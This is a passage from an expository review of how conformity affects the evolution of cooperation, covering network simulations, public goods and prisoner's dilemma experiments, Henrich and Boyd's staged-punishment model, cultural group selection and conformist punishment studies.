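In a coordination game, each behaviour becomes more profitable as more people adopt it, as with driving on the left or the right. Such games have two stable outcomes even without conformity, and conformity moves the tipping point between them toward one half, which can help or hurt. For example, conformity makes it harder for a better convention to spread if that convention could otherwise have taken over from a starting share of 30%.

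In an evasion game, each behaviour is most profitable when it is rare. For example, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each prefer the other to clear it, but either would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Payoff-biased copying then keeps some people shovelling and some not. Strong conformity instead leaves everyone doing the same thing, which can raise or lower average earnings. In the snowdrift example, universal shovelling and universal refusal both become stable outcomes.

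The calculations so far assume a population so large that chance does not matter. Molleman and colleagues also simulated groups of 30, where one person at a time compares themselves with another and may switch strategy. Without conformity, cooperation was less likely to take over the group than under random copying, whatever its starting share. Adding conformity made the outcome depend more on the starting share. A large majority of cooperators became more likely to take over, while small minorities of cooperators still nearly always died out.

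Molleman and colleagues then asked whether cooperation could spread from group to group. They divided 1,000 simulated people into between 10 and 200 groups and started with a single cooperator. People usually copied members of their own group, but occasionally someone compared earnings with a member of another group. Cooperation had a better chance of taking over the population when a larger share of learning within groups was conformist. But it spread more easily when that same share of learning was random instead, under every combination they tried, so the first result isn't evidence that conformity itself helps cooperation spread. A cooperator who appears in a group of defectors earns less than the others and is in the minority, so copying the successful and copying the majority both push that person to switch back.

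Molleman and colleagues concluded that conformity hinders the evolution of cooperation, contrary to earlier claims. Their conclusion depends on cooperation having to enter each new group one person at a time. They mention another simulation in which conformity promoted cooperation because whole groups could replace others, so a cooperative group that took over a rival's territory kept its cooperative majority.

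### Clusters on a lattice

In most of these models, anyone in a population or group can meet anyone else. But real people deal mainly with neighbours, relatives and colleagues, so many researchers have placed simulated players on a network where each interacts only with those linked to them. Cooperators can then form clusters and benefit mostly from one another, an effect known as network reciprocity.

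Most of these simulations use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does best by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the common "weak" version, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, which is more than 1, and anyone who meets a defector earns nothing. This version puts cooperators at less of a disadvantage than a public goods game does, because cooperating and defecting earn the same against a defector. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) applies the equation for the two copying biases to this game. When anyone can meet anyone, cooperation can persist only if a is greater than (T − 1)/(2T − 1), which is 1/6 when T is 1.25. Here too, cooperators who start in the minority always disappear.

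Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, obtained much better results for cooperation on a square lattice, where each player has four neighbours. Some of their players were conformists, who nearly always adopted the most common behaviour among their neighbours. The others compared earnings with one neighbour at a time and usually copied them if the neighbour had earned more. Without conformists, defectors took over completely once T exceeded 1.037. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to a T of about 1.5.

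The explanation is that conformists gradually straighten the borders between clusters. A defector who juts out into a cooperative area has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, more than any of them. A conformist in that position will still join the majority and cooperate. Conformist cooperators who jut out among defectors switch to defection in the same way. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to surface tension, which makes a drop of water round.

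Cooperators have an advantage along straight borders between clusters of cooperators and defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite has only one and earns T. Players who copy high earners therefore tend to copy the cooperator, and the cooperating cluster expands. This process also needs conformists, who straighten the border but favour neither side. When every player was a conformist, cooperation averaged 50% because half the simulations ended in full cooperation and half in full defection.

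This mechanism depends on spatial structure. In one illustration with a T of 1.45 and 81% conformists, defectors spread across most of a lattice of 10,000 players before the single surviving cluster of cooperators began to grow. In a laboratory group of four or five, everyone plays with everyone else, so cooperators cannot shelter inside a cluster and there is no border to straighten. When Szolnoki and Perc removed the lattice and let all players mix, average cooperation never exceeded 50%, and defectors always won if fewer than half the players were conformists.

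### Well-connected players

Many social networks are less regular than a lattice. In a scale-free network, most players have few links and a small number of "hubs" have very many. These networks can support a great deal of cooperation when players choose whom to copy only by payoff. Hubs play more games, so they usually earn more than their neighbours, who copy them. If a hub defects, its neighbours start defecting too, which sharply reduces the hub's earnings, and it may then copy a cooperator. A hub that cooperates earns even more as its neighbours begin to cooperate.

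Peña and colleagues found that conformity disrupts this process. Their players usually copied by payoff but followed the local majority with probability a. A hub nearly always earns more than a poorly connected neighbour, so it rarely copies that neighbour by payoff, but it may do so through conformity if most of its neighbours behave the same way. Cooperation usually dips early in a simulation, which leaves many hubs with mostly defecting neighbours. In one run, with T at 1.35 and a at only 0.1, the best-connected player began as a cooperator, switched to defection around the hundredth step, and soon had no cooperating neighbours left.

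With the same T and no conformity, about 90% of players eventually cooperated. When Peña and colleagues added conformity, each population moved quickly to either full cooperation or full defection. Raising the starting share of cooperators from 45% to 55% could reverse the result. Conformity was harmless or helpful on these networks mainly when T was low, or when players averaged four links and a was below 0.3.

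Conformity consistently helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on rings, where all players had the same number of neighbours, even when cooperators began in the minority. This is consistent with the tipping point above one half in a mixed population, because a player on a ring sees only their neighbours, and a cluster of cooperators can be a local majority even if most of the population defects.

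The result for hubs depends on how one counts earnings. Peña and colleagues added up each player's earnings from all links, which gives hubs a large advantage. Szolnoki and Perc found that conformity had a negligible or slightly harmful effect when they counted earnings this way. But when they divided each player's earnings by the number of links, conformity helped on scale-free networks too. Dividing makes sense if links take time or money to maintain, but it also removes most of the benefit that scale-free networks bring to cooperation, leaving less for conformity to disrupt.

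Who conforms also matters. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, compared populations where the conformists were mostly hubs (players with many links), mostly players with few links, or chosen at random. Cooperation was highest when poorly connected players conformed and lowest when hubs did. Hubs that looked for better earnings could discover the benefits of cooperation, and their conformist neighbours then followed them in large numbers. The same pattern appeared on networks with random links, and on regular networks when some players were better than others at passing on their behaviour.

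An experiment with people playing the ultimatum game gives this idea some support. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and neither gets anything if the offer is rejected. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, a first stage identified responders with a strong preference for fairness. When these people then occupied the hubs of a network, their neighbours made fairer offers. However, responders can punish a low offer by rejecting it, and contributors in an ordinary public goods game have no such power.

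### Public goods games on networks

Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016), in *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, studied games played in groups rather than pairs. Each player on a square lattice belonged to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. Cooperators contributed one unit to each of their groups. Each group's contributions were multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among its members, so the marginal return was r/5. As in the first model by Szolnoki and Perc, some players followed the local majority and the rest copied others based on payoff.

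Without conformists, everyone ended up defecting if the marginal return was below about 0.75 and cooperating if it was above about 1.1, where contributors get back more than they put in. Between these values, cooperators and defectors coexisted. Conformists narrowed this middle range. When nearly all players conformed, full cooperation became possible at a marginal return of about 0.76.

Conformity worked against cooperation near the lower end of the range. At a marginal return of 0.75, some cooperators survived when there were no conformists, but defectors took over when between 20% and 70% of players were conformists. At higher returns, conformists eliminated the remaining defectors. If more than about 97% of players conformed, the winning side was random. In this model, conformity mostly turns partial agreement into complete agreement, and the payoffs usually determine whether the group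 agrees on contributing.

Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, did not divide the population into two types. Each of their 1,000 players had a personal weight of conformity, which stayed the same throughout. In every round, player i looked at a randomly chosen neighbour j and copied j's behaviour with probability

(1 − a_i) × (j's payoff advantage) + a_i × (share of i's neighbourhood that behaves like j).

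The payoff advantage is zero if j earned less than i. Otherwise, it is the difference between their payoffs as a fraction of the largest difference between i and any neighbour. The neighbourhood includes player i. Suppose that i's weight of conformity is 0.5, and that j is the only cooperator in a neighbourhood of five and has a payoff advantage of 0.5. Player i then copies j with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

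The second part of this rule gives common behaviours more than their proportional share of influence, because a common behaviour is more likely to appear in the chosen neighbour and players are then more likely to copy it. In a large, mixed population, the second part alone changes the share of cooperators, p, by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), just as full conformity does in Henrich and Boyd's equation.

Manfredi and colleagues started with half the players cooperating and averaged the results of 300 simulations for each combination of settings. Players had four neighbours on average, so an average group had five members, and r = 3 corresponds to a marginal return of 0.6 in a group of that size.

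| Network | Without conformity | With conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | All defect at r = 2 or below; mixed results at r = 3; cooperators dominate at r = 4 and above, but some defectors survive | Everyone cooperates at r = 4 and above; with strong conformity, also at r = 3 |
| Small-world (a ring with a few links redirected at random) | Defection dominates up to r = 3; cooperation dominates from r = 4 | Averages hardly change; strong conformity occasionally reverses the outcome |
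| Scale-free | Mixed results at r = 3; everyone cooperates at r = 4 and above | Each population ends with full cooperation or full defection; strong conformity makes full cooperation about as likely as not at r = 3 and above |

On the ring, isolated defectors survive payoff-biased copying because they earn more than the cooperators around them. Conformity gives them a reason to switch, since all their neighbours cooperate. On the scale-free network, conformity again leaves hubs open to influence from their less connected neighbours. Strong conformity also allowed some of these populations to reach full cooperation at r = 2 or below, where payoff-biased copying always led to defection. It did so by making players less responsive to payoffs, whether or not the payoffs favoured cooperation.

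Such models are sensitive to details. In the small-world results, redirecting only 5% of a ring's links removed most of conformity's benefit to cooperation. The models also do little to explain cooperation in ordinary laboratory games. At the marginal return of 0.4 that many experimenters use, which corresponds to r = 2 on the ring, everyone in the model eventually defects with or without conformity.

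### What people do on networks

All of these network results come from simulations in which the researcher decides how players copy. Experiments with people give different results. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, analysed two experiments conducted in Zaragoza. In one, 625 people played on a square lattice with four neighbours each. In the other, 604 people played on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each of 52 rounds, participants chose whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once, and they could see what each neighbour had done and earned.

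The payoffs were those of a weak prisoner's dilemma with a T of 1.43. At almost the same value, Szolnoki and Perc's simulated lattice ended in full defection without conformists and in nearly full cooperation when about 80% of players were conformists. Among the human players, cooperation began at about 60% and levelled off at about 35%, on both the lattice and the irregular network. The experiment was far shorter than the simulations, so cooperation might have changed further, but the players showed no sign of converging quickly on one strategy.

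Other experiments on fixed networks have produced less cooperation than the models predict. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) studied 400 people on lattices that either stayed fixed or changed after every interaction, and noted how far human cooperation falls short of theoretical predictions (*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*). *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) describes low to medium cooperation among people arranged in rings of 18, each with four neighbours. These participants responded to their neighbours' past cooperation rather than their neighbours' earnings.

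Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, provide the closest test for public goods games. They recruited people online to play ten rounds in networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random arrangement, and included a ring of loosely connected groups and a small-world network. The network structure had no significant effect on average contributions, but the networks were probably too small for large clusters to form, and none had hubs.

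Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed either everything or nothing. People reduced their contributions next to low contributors as readily as they raised them next to high contributors. Conformity predicts this symmetry, though reciprocity could also produce it. But the benefit of a generous player reached only that player's direct neighbours, so cooperation did not spread outward as it does from clusters in the simulations.

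One possible reason is that people do not copy their more successful neighbours. In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) simulated many learning rules and found that network structure generally makes no difference when players ignore their neighbours' earnings. This also affects the lattice models of conformity, in which cooperative clusters grow only if some players compare earnings. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) gave simulated players the behaviour seen in experiments. A few usually cooperated, others usually defected, and most were "moody" conditional cooperators, who respond to their neighbours' cooperation mainly when they have just cooperated themselves. With this mixture, network structure neither promoted nor reduced cooperation.

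However, whether people ignore earnings is not settled. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play on small lattices for 50 rounds and showed only some of them what their neighbours had earned. Those who could see earnings tended to copy more successful neighbours, especially when the gap in earnings was large. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds whether or not players could see earnings. Payoff-biased copying may therefore exist but be too weak to produce the effects that the models predict.

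Realpe-Gómez and colleagues reproduced the Zaragoza results with a model that combines learning from earnings with a different kind of conformity. Their players learn from what they earned and what they could have earned, but are also influenced by a norm of cooperation. That influence is stronger if they cooperated in the last round and if more of their neighbours did. The model matches both the decline in cooperation from 60% to 35% and the final differences in how often individuals cooperated. But its norm always prescribes cooperation, so players are not simply following the majority, and no norm pushes them to defect when most of their neighbours do.

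A good fit also does not show that people respond to a norm. In separate experiments by Horita and colleagues, which Realpe-Gómez and colleagues discuss, simple learning from one's own earnings explained behaviour about as well as moody conditional cooperation. The two explanations are hard to separate because players can work out from their earnings how many neighbours cooperated. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues therefore suggest experiments in which players cannot do this.

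## How conformity could keep punishment, and so cooperation, in place

Contributors earn less than free riders in the same group, so conformity can protect contribution directly only if it is very strong. But punishing free riders barely reduces people's earnings when there are almost none to punish. Weak conformity might therefore be enough to keep people punishing, and the threat of punishment could then keep them contributing. Henrich and Boyd proposed this explanation in a 2001 paper, where they also showed how hard it is for conformity to sustain contribution directly.

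### Second-order free riding

In many public goods experiments, players see what the others contributed and can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. If enough players punish free riders, contributing becomes the more profitable choice. But punishment is itself a public good, because everyone benefits when a free rider starts to contribute, including players who didn't pay to punish. Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, earn more than punishers. People who copy high earners therefore gradually stop punishing, and free riding becomes profitable again.

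Punishing the second-order free riders raises the same problem again, since whoever punishes them also loses by doing so. Henrich and Boyd were dissatisfied with the existing answers. Some theorists left punishment to the state, but people cooperated before there were states. Others assumed that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but even a tiny loss brings the problem back. A few assumed an endless chain of people punishing those who fail to punish those who fail to punish, which Henrich and Boyd saw as a mathematical trick.

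### Punishment in stages

In their model, groups of N people first decide whether to contribute, at a cost C. In the first punishment stage, they can punish members who did not contribute. In the second, they can punish members who did not punish in the first, and so on up to a last stage. Nobody can punish those who fail to punish in that last stage. Punishing one person costs the punisher k and takes h from the person punished, where k is smaller than h, which is smaller than C.

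People learn what to do at each stage separately, so someone might contribute, ignore free riders and still punish others for ignoring them. People who mean to contribute or punish mistakenly fail to do so with a small probability e. After each round, people copy one another using the rule from the previous section, which combines copying high earners with conformity, where conformity has weight a.

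Suppose that nearly everyone contributes and punishes, and that there is only one punishment stage. About N·e members fail to contribute by mistake, so a punisher spends N·e·k, and a second-order free rider saves that amount. The model measures this saving against the largest difference in earnings, which is roughly what a person loses when the whole group punishes them, N·h. Group size cancels out, and punishers are at a scaled disadvantage of e·k/h. Conformity outweighs a disadvantage this small if its weight is above approximately

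a₁ = e · (k/h).

With e = 0.01, N = 20 and k/h = 0.5, the group makes 0.2 mistakes per round on average, so a punisher spends 0.2k. Someone punished by the whole group loses 20h, or 40k. The threshold for the conformity weight is 0.2/40 = 0.005, so a weight of half a percent can protect punishment. Protecting contribution directly takes more than 50% on the same kind of scale.

The second stage needs even less conformity, because members have to punish non-punishers only if somebody fails to contribute and somebody else then fails to punish. Each further stage requires one more mistake, which multiplies the conformity threshold by about N·e, here 0.2.

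| Last stage | Who is punished there | Average cost to a punisher per round | Conformity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those who did not contribute | 0.2k | 0.005 |
| 2 | Those who did not punish at stage 1 | 0.04k | 0.001 |
| 3 | Those who did not punish at stage 2 | 0.008k | 0.0002 |
| 4 | Those who did not punish at stage 3 | 0.0016k | 0.00004 |

However weak conformity is, it will exceed the threshold at some stage.

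These thresholds are low partly because of how the model scales earnings. If people judged the saving against the loss from a single punishment, h, instead of punishment by all 20 members, the first threshold would be about 0.09. The thresholds also apply only when nearly everyone already complies. In the Zurich experiment, about 30% of participants were free riders. If the same share of a group of 20 did not contribute, each punisher would have to punish six people per round, and the weight on conformity would have to be about 0.13 even if everybody else punished too.

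Extra stages also help much less in large groups. With 200 members and the same error rate, someone fails to contribute in 87% of rounds, so occasions for further punishment remain common. In Henrich and Boyd's full formula, the cost of punishing then falls by only 13% per stage. But the first threshold is still 0.005, so a large group with slightly more conformity than that does not need the extra stages.

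### From the last stage back to contribution

Suppose conformity has a weight of 0.002 in the group of 20. That is too weak to protect the first punishment stage but strong enough to protect the second, so people go on punishing non-punishers. Anyone who ignores free riders now saves 0.2k per round on average, but loses about 40k whenever there is a free rider to punish, which happens in 18% of rounds. People who copy high earners will therefore punish free riders. Free riders then lose about 20h, so contributing pays if it costs less than that. Conformity is needed only at the last stage, because the cooperative choice earns more at every earlier stage.

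Even punishment by the entire group cannot sustain cooperation if contributing costs much more than being punished. If contributing costs only a little more, conformity at the contribution stage can make up the difference. For example, the conformity weight must be above 1/6 if punishment by everyone takes away 80% of what a free rider saves, and above 1/3 if it takes away half. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this combination of punishment and conformity could explain why Americans pay more tax than the penalties alone would justify, and why people bother to vote.

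It is harder to see how people would learn how to behave at the later stages. In the group of 20, a failure to contribute followed by a failure to punish occurs in about one round in 30. The third stage requires another failure and comes into play in fewer than one round in 150. Members would therefore hardly ever see whether others punish at these stages, yet this is where the chain relies most on conformity, and the model assumes that members can copy whatever is most common.

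### Why a group would start to cooperate

A group where nobody contributes and nobody punishes is also stable. A lone punisher would have to punish everyone else, and conformity would add to the pressure to stop. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge this limitation: "By itself, the present model does not provide an explanation for human cooperation."

Punishment can also enforce harmful customs. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a variant of the public goods game in which contributing reduced the earnings of both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, so the group lost money. Henrich (2021), in *Game Theory in Cultural Evolution*, notes that in models, punishment and reputation can sustain costly norms whether or not anyone benefits, and gives foot binding and some food taboos as examples. Conformity and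 punishment can therefore keep a group at full contribution or at a worse outcome, so another process has to favour contribution.

Henrich and Boyd's possible explanation is cultural group selection, in which a group's customs spread because that group does better than others or because others imitate it. A cooperative group may produce more and grow faster, or win wars. Its members may also be visibly better off, so people in neighbouring groups copy them. Such payoff-biased copying undermines cooperation within a group but favours it between groups, because members of cooperative groups earn more on average.

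Such competition can favour contributors only if groups differ enough. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, derives the general condition for costly helping to spread. In the four-player game with a marginal return of 0.4, a contributed token costs the contributor a net 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. The condition then implies that contributors earn more than free riders across the whole population only if the share of contributors among their groupmates is more than 50 percentage points higher than among free riders' groupmates. This gap doesn't arise if people regroup at random every round, but conformity and punishment can maintain it by keeping each group close to its own custom.

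One group still has to become cooperative first. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) suggest in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that this could happen by accident. They imagine a lakeside village where a few low-status fishermen cooperate among themselves. The weather changes, fish becomes the main source of protein, and the fishermen gain prestige. Other villagers copy the fishermen's cooperative habits along with their fishing methods, until most of the village cooperates.

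### The dispute over cultural group selection

In 2008, Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and Kevin Foster argued that cultural transmission can make it harder for altruism to evolve. In their models, altruism spread under a narrower range of conditions when people copied successful individuals than when they inherited behaviour from their parents. Lehmann and Feldman also modelled conformity that year and found that conformity made it harder for a rare altruistic behaviour to become more common.

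Boyd and colleagues reply that these results depend on how quickly groups mix. In the conformity model, everyone moves to a new group each generation, so a group that happens to contain many altruists breaks up before it can benefit from them. Conformity works against altruists in this model because they are rare everywhere. The other models assume that copying is weak compared with the flow of people and ideas between groups.

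Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people who took 2% of their role models from other groups. People followed one of two customs, and each custom earned people more where it was common. At the start, everyone in half of the groups followed one custom and everyone in the other half followed the other, so the gap in groupmates' customs, measured as in the four-player example, was 100 percentage points. The gap soon fell to about 20 points when people responded weakly to earnings, but stayed at about 80 when they responded strongly.

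Strong copying also kept a beneficial custom in the group where it began, because anyone who tried it elsewhere was in the minority. To make the custom spread, Boyd and colleagues had to let people copy only neighbouring groups or let failing groups die out. In one simulation with 50 groups of 1,000, a group without the custom had a 1.5% chance of disappearing each year, and settlers from a single surviving group took its place. The custom then spread from one group to others over 500 simulated years. Molleman and colleagues similarly found that conformity hinders cooperation when cooperation must enter each group one person at a time.

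Both sides' results follow from their assumptions, so they disagree mainly about how much human groups differ and how long those differences last. Boyd and colleagues point out that peoples living a few kilometres apart can have strikingly different moral systems. This supports their assumption that differences between groups last, but conformity is only one possible reason why they do.

Other researchers doubt that group competition is necessary. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without it. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), who support cultural group selection, accept that it cannot account for human cooperation on its own, and add small-scale cooperation and purely selfish motives to their explanation.

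### Letting conformity evolve

Cultural group selection can also support punishment without conformity. In a 2003 simulation by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson, groups with more cooperators tended to win conflicts, and the winners replaced the losers. People copied high earners, and nobody punished non-punishers. Punishment and cooperation could persist, but not in large groups when migration was frequent and conflict was rare.

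Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn (2007), in *When in Rome, do as the Romans do*, added conformists to this simulation. It had 128 groups, with 64 members each in the baseline. Each person could free ride, contribute, or contribute and punish free riders. People inherited one of two ways of learning. Imitators compared their earnings with another group member's and were more likely to copy someone who earned more, while conformists always adopted the most common behaviour in their group.

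Every year, 1.5% of paired groups went to war, and the group with fewer free riders had the better chance of winning. For example, a group with 10% free riders had a 75% chance of beating one with 60% free riders. At the start, 127 groups consisted entirely of free-riding imitators, and one consisted of conformists who contributed and punished.

| Available in the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither punishment nor conformity | Moderate cooperation, but only in small groups |
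| Punishment only | More cooperation, but less in larger groups |
| Conformity only | Cooperation in much larger groups than with neither |
| Both | Very high cooperation, which increases with group size |

Conformity helps maintain punishment by stopping a slow loss of punishers. Each time a free rider appears among imitators, punishers incur a cost to drive them out, and contributors who do not punish replace a few of the punishers. In the baseline model, contributing cost 0.2 and being punished by the whole group cost 0.8, so free riding became profitable once fewer than a quarter of the group punished. Conformists replace the lost punishers, because newcomers who conform start punishing wherever punishment is the most common behaviour. These newcomers also benefit from conforming, since they stop free riding before anyone has reason to punish them.

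With both punishment and conformity, cooperation stayed high when Guzmán and colleagues halved the rate of conflict or raised migration from 1% to 5%. They also found that conformity could evolve even if cooperation was the only problem people faced. Henrich and Boyd had doubted this and treated conformity in public goods problems as a side effect of its usefulness elsewhere.

However, the simulated conformists ignored earnings completely, which corresponds to a conformity weight of 1 in Henrich and Boyd's equation. That is far above the thresholds that made the 2001 argument attractive. Because the conformists ignored earnings, conformity could support cooperation in this model without punishment. The simulation also began with a cooperative group already in place, so it shows how cooperation could spread from such a group but not how the group could arise.

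### Whether people punish like this

The idea that people punish non-punishers has few defenders. Henrich's 2021 review calls it "(arguably) implausible" and presents weak conformity as a way to do without it. Weak conformity is enough if its weight is above the first threshold, 0.005 in the example, because people then need to punish only free riders. Below that threshold, the model still depends on people punishing non-punishers.

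The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that people will pay to punish when an experimenter offers them the option, but that there is little evidence that they do so in small societies outside the laboratory. In his review, Henrich accepts that punishment by people who were not harmed is rare in some small-scale societies, and suggests that its use is a product of cultural evolution.

The review also describes ways to enforce contributions that require less sacrifice from the enforcer. In a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, people refuse to help those who did not contribute. Refusing spares them the sacrifice of helping, so they have no reason to leave enforcement to others. In a 2019 model by Rahul Bhui and colleagues, based partly on village life in the South Pacific, people can steal from those with bad reputations. These methods could explain cooperation where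 costly punishment is rare, but conformity is less necessary to sustain them, because those who enforce the norm gain by doing so.

In the laboratory, at least, punishing free riders can become a custom. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran series of ten-person groups as successive generations in a public goods game where punishment worked better when more players joined in. Each generation either received written advice from the previous one or included some of its members, and over the generations the groups came to coordinate their punishment. Players could also message one another, so they may have been persuaded rather than copying the majority.

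### An experiment on conformist punishment

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, tested more directly whether people punish more when others do. They recruited 999 Americans online to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator 9. Players could then assign a defecting partner up to 10 deduction points. Each deduction point took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the partner.

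Before learning what their partner had done, participants filled in a table with 11 rows, much like the contribution table of Fischbacher and colleagues. The rows described a reference group of 50 people who had played the game earlier. About half of the participants stated how severely they would punish a defector at each possible share of cooperators in that group, and the others at each possible average level of punishment. The reference group could not affect the participants' earnings, so they had no reason to reciprocate its behaviour or coordinate with it.

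| | Told how many others cooperated | Told how much others punished |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 498 | 501 |
| Never punished | 36% | 45% |
| *Among those who punished:* | | |
| Punished more as the figure rose | 33.7% ("norm enforcement") | 45.5% ("conformist punishment") |
| Always punished equally | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| Punished less as the figure rose | 19.5% | Almost none |

Conformist punishers made up about a quarter of all participants in their half of the experiment. They assigned 0.8 deduction points on average when the reference group assigned none, and 6.5 when it assigned 10. The overall effect was much smaller because most participants did not respond this way. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) estimated in the working-paper version, *Conditional punishment*, that participants assigned 0.16 more points for each additional point the reference group assigned. A ten-percentage-point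 difference in cooperation had a weaker effect, of 0.05 deduction points.

This shows that others' punishment influences some people even when they have nothing to gain from following it, but not that people copy the majority disproportionately, as Henrich and Boyd's model requires. Conformist punishers often matched the reference group's average exactly. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that these participants were simply copying, but if everyone matched the average, the level of punishment would stay the same, and conformity would not offset the cost of punishing. Filling in all the rows at once may also have encouraged participants to vary their answers.

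Many of those who always punished equally seem to have had a different motive. Among those who had cooperated, the most common choice was 8 deduction points, which leaves both players with 1 point from the game. This suggests that they wanted to remove the defector's advantage.

### What conformist punishers do to cooperation

Li and colleagues then simulated populations with four fixed types of agent: those who always punished defectors, those who never did, norm enforcers and conformist punishers. In the main version, norm enforcers punished if they believed more than half of the population cooperated, and conformist punishers did so if they believed more than half punished. Agents of all four types cooperated if they believed more than half punished. They based these beliefs on samples of the population and occasionally made mistakes.

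If samples are complete and mistakes extremely rare, cooperation prevails in the long run when

(share who always punish) + ½ × (share of norm enforcers + share of conformist punishers) > ½.

The shares in the experiment fall short of this. At most about 19% of participants always punished equally, 22% were norm enforcers and 25% were conformist punishers. Even if nobody belonged to two types, the sum is only about 0.42. But the cut-off of one half is a simplification. Defecting gained a player 7 points in the experiment, and people in the pool from which the reference groups came assigned defectors an average of 2.7 deduction points, which reduced a defector's earnings by about 8 points. Punishment at that level was already just enough to make defection unprofitable.

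In shorter-run simulations of 100 agents, who each sampled 10 others, cooperation never became established when 30% always punished and nobody else did. Adding norm enforcers kept cooperation high once it was common, but cooperation could take a long time to get started. With conformist punishers instead, cooperation emerged and collapsed quickly, again and again. When both conditional types were present, cooperation rose rapidly and stayed high.

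Small samples explain much of this instability. If 70% of a population punishes, someone who samples ten people has a 15% chance of seeing no more than five punishers. A conformist who sees so few will stop punishing, which makes others more likely to stop too. The same process can start punishment by accident when it is rare. In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity keeps punishment stable because people copy as if they knew exactly how common it was. When people have to judge from a few examples, conformity can reduce punishment as easily as increase it.

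## Moving toward the group average in a repeated game

In most of the models so far, a person either contributes or does not. Players in a laboratory game usually choose an amount, so they can also move part of the way toward the others. Under the averaging rule, a player's next contribution is

own contribution + p × (mean of the others' contributions − own contribution).

The weight p is 0 for a player who never changes their contribution and 1 for a player who contributes the others' average from the last round.

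### What averaging does to a group

Suppose four players contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0, and each has a p of 0.5. The player who gave 20 sees the others average 6.7 and moves halfway there, to 13.3. The player who gave 0 sees an average of 13.3 and moves up to 6.7. The other two see an average of 10 and stay where they are. The group's mean stays at 10 in every round while the differences between players disappear. The two right-hand columns of the table show what happens if the player who gave 0 never moves.

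| Round | All four average | Mean | One player stays at 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 20, 10, 10, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3, 10, 10, 6.7 | 10 | 13.3, 10, 10, 0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11.1, 10, 10, 8.9 | 10 | 10, 8.9, 8.9, 0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 10.4, 10, 10, 9.6 | 10 | 8.0, 7.6, 7.6, 0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 0 | 1.9 |

The mean stays constant when all players have the same p because the upward and downward moves cancel. Each round multiplies every player's distance from the mean by 1 − pn/(n − 1), where n is the number of players. With four players and a p of 0.5, this factor is one third. If p is 1, the players overshoot the mean, so the one who gave 20 falls to 6.7 and the one who gave 0 rises to 13.3, but their differences still shrink by two thirds.

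If players differ in p, the group drifts toward the contributions of those who move least. The final level is an average of the first contributions, with each player weighted by 1/p. In the example, if the player who gave 20 has a p of 0.25 and the others have 0.5, the group settles at 12. If the player who gave 0 has the lower p instead, it settles at 8. A player who never moves eventually brings everyone else to their own contribution, whether it is high or low. If the player who gave 20 never moved, the group's mean would rise to 18.1 by the tenth round.

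Averaging explains very well why members of a group come to contribute similar amounts. It also preserves differences between groups whose membership stays the same, since groups that start with average contributions of 6 and 14 stay at those levels. But it does not explain where a group starts, and equal averaging predicts that average contributions will hold steady, when they usually fall.

### Why it can pay to start high among followers

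*Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) models how first contributions evolve in a population of players who use the averaging rule. A strategy is a pair (x, p), where x is the share of the endowment a player contributes in the first round. The strategy (0, 0) always free rides, and (1, 0) always contributes everything. The strategy (1, 1) contributes everything in the first round and then matches the others' average. With two players, this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

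The same group plays repeatedly, with a fixed chance of another round each time. Suppose a group has four players and a game lasts ten rounds on average. Contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If one player starts one token higher than everyone else, the group's total rises by one token in every round, because moving toward the group average leaves that average unchanged. The extra total returns an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 tokens to that player over the game.

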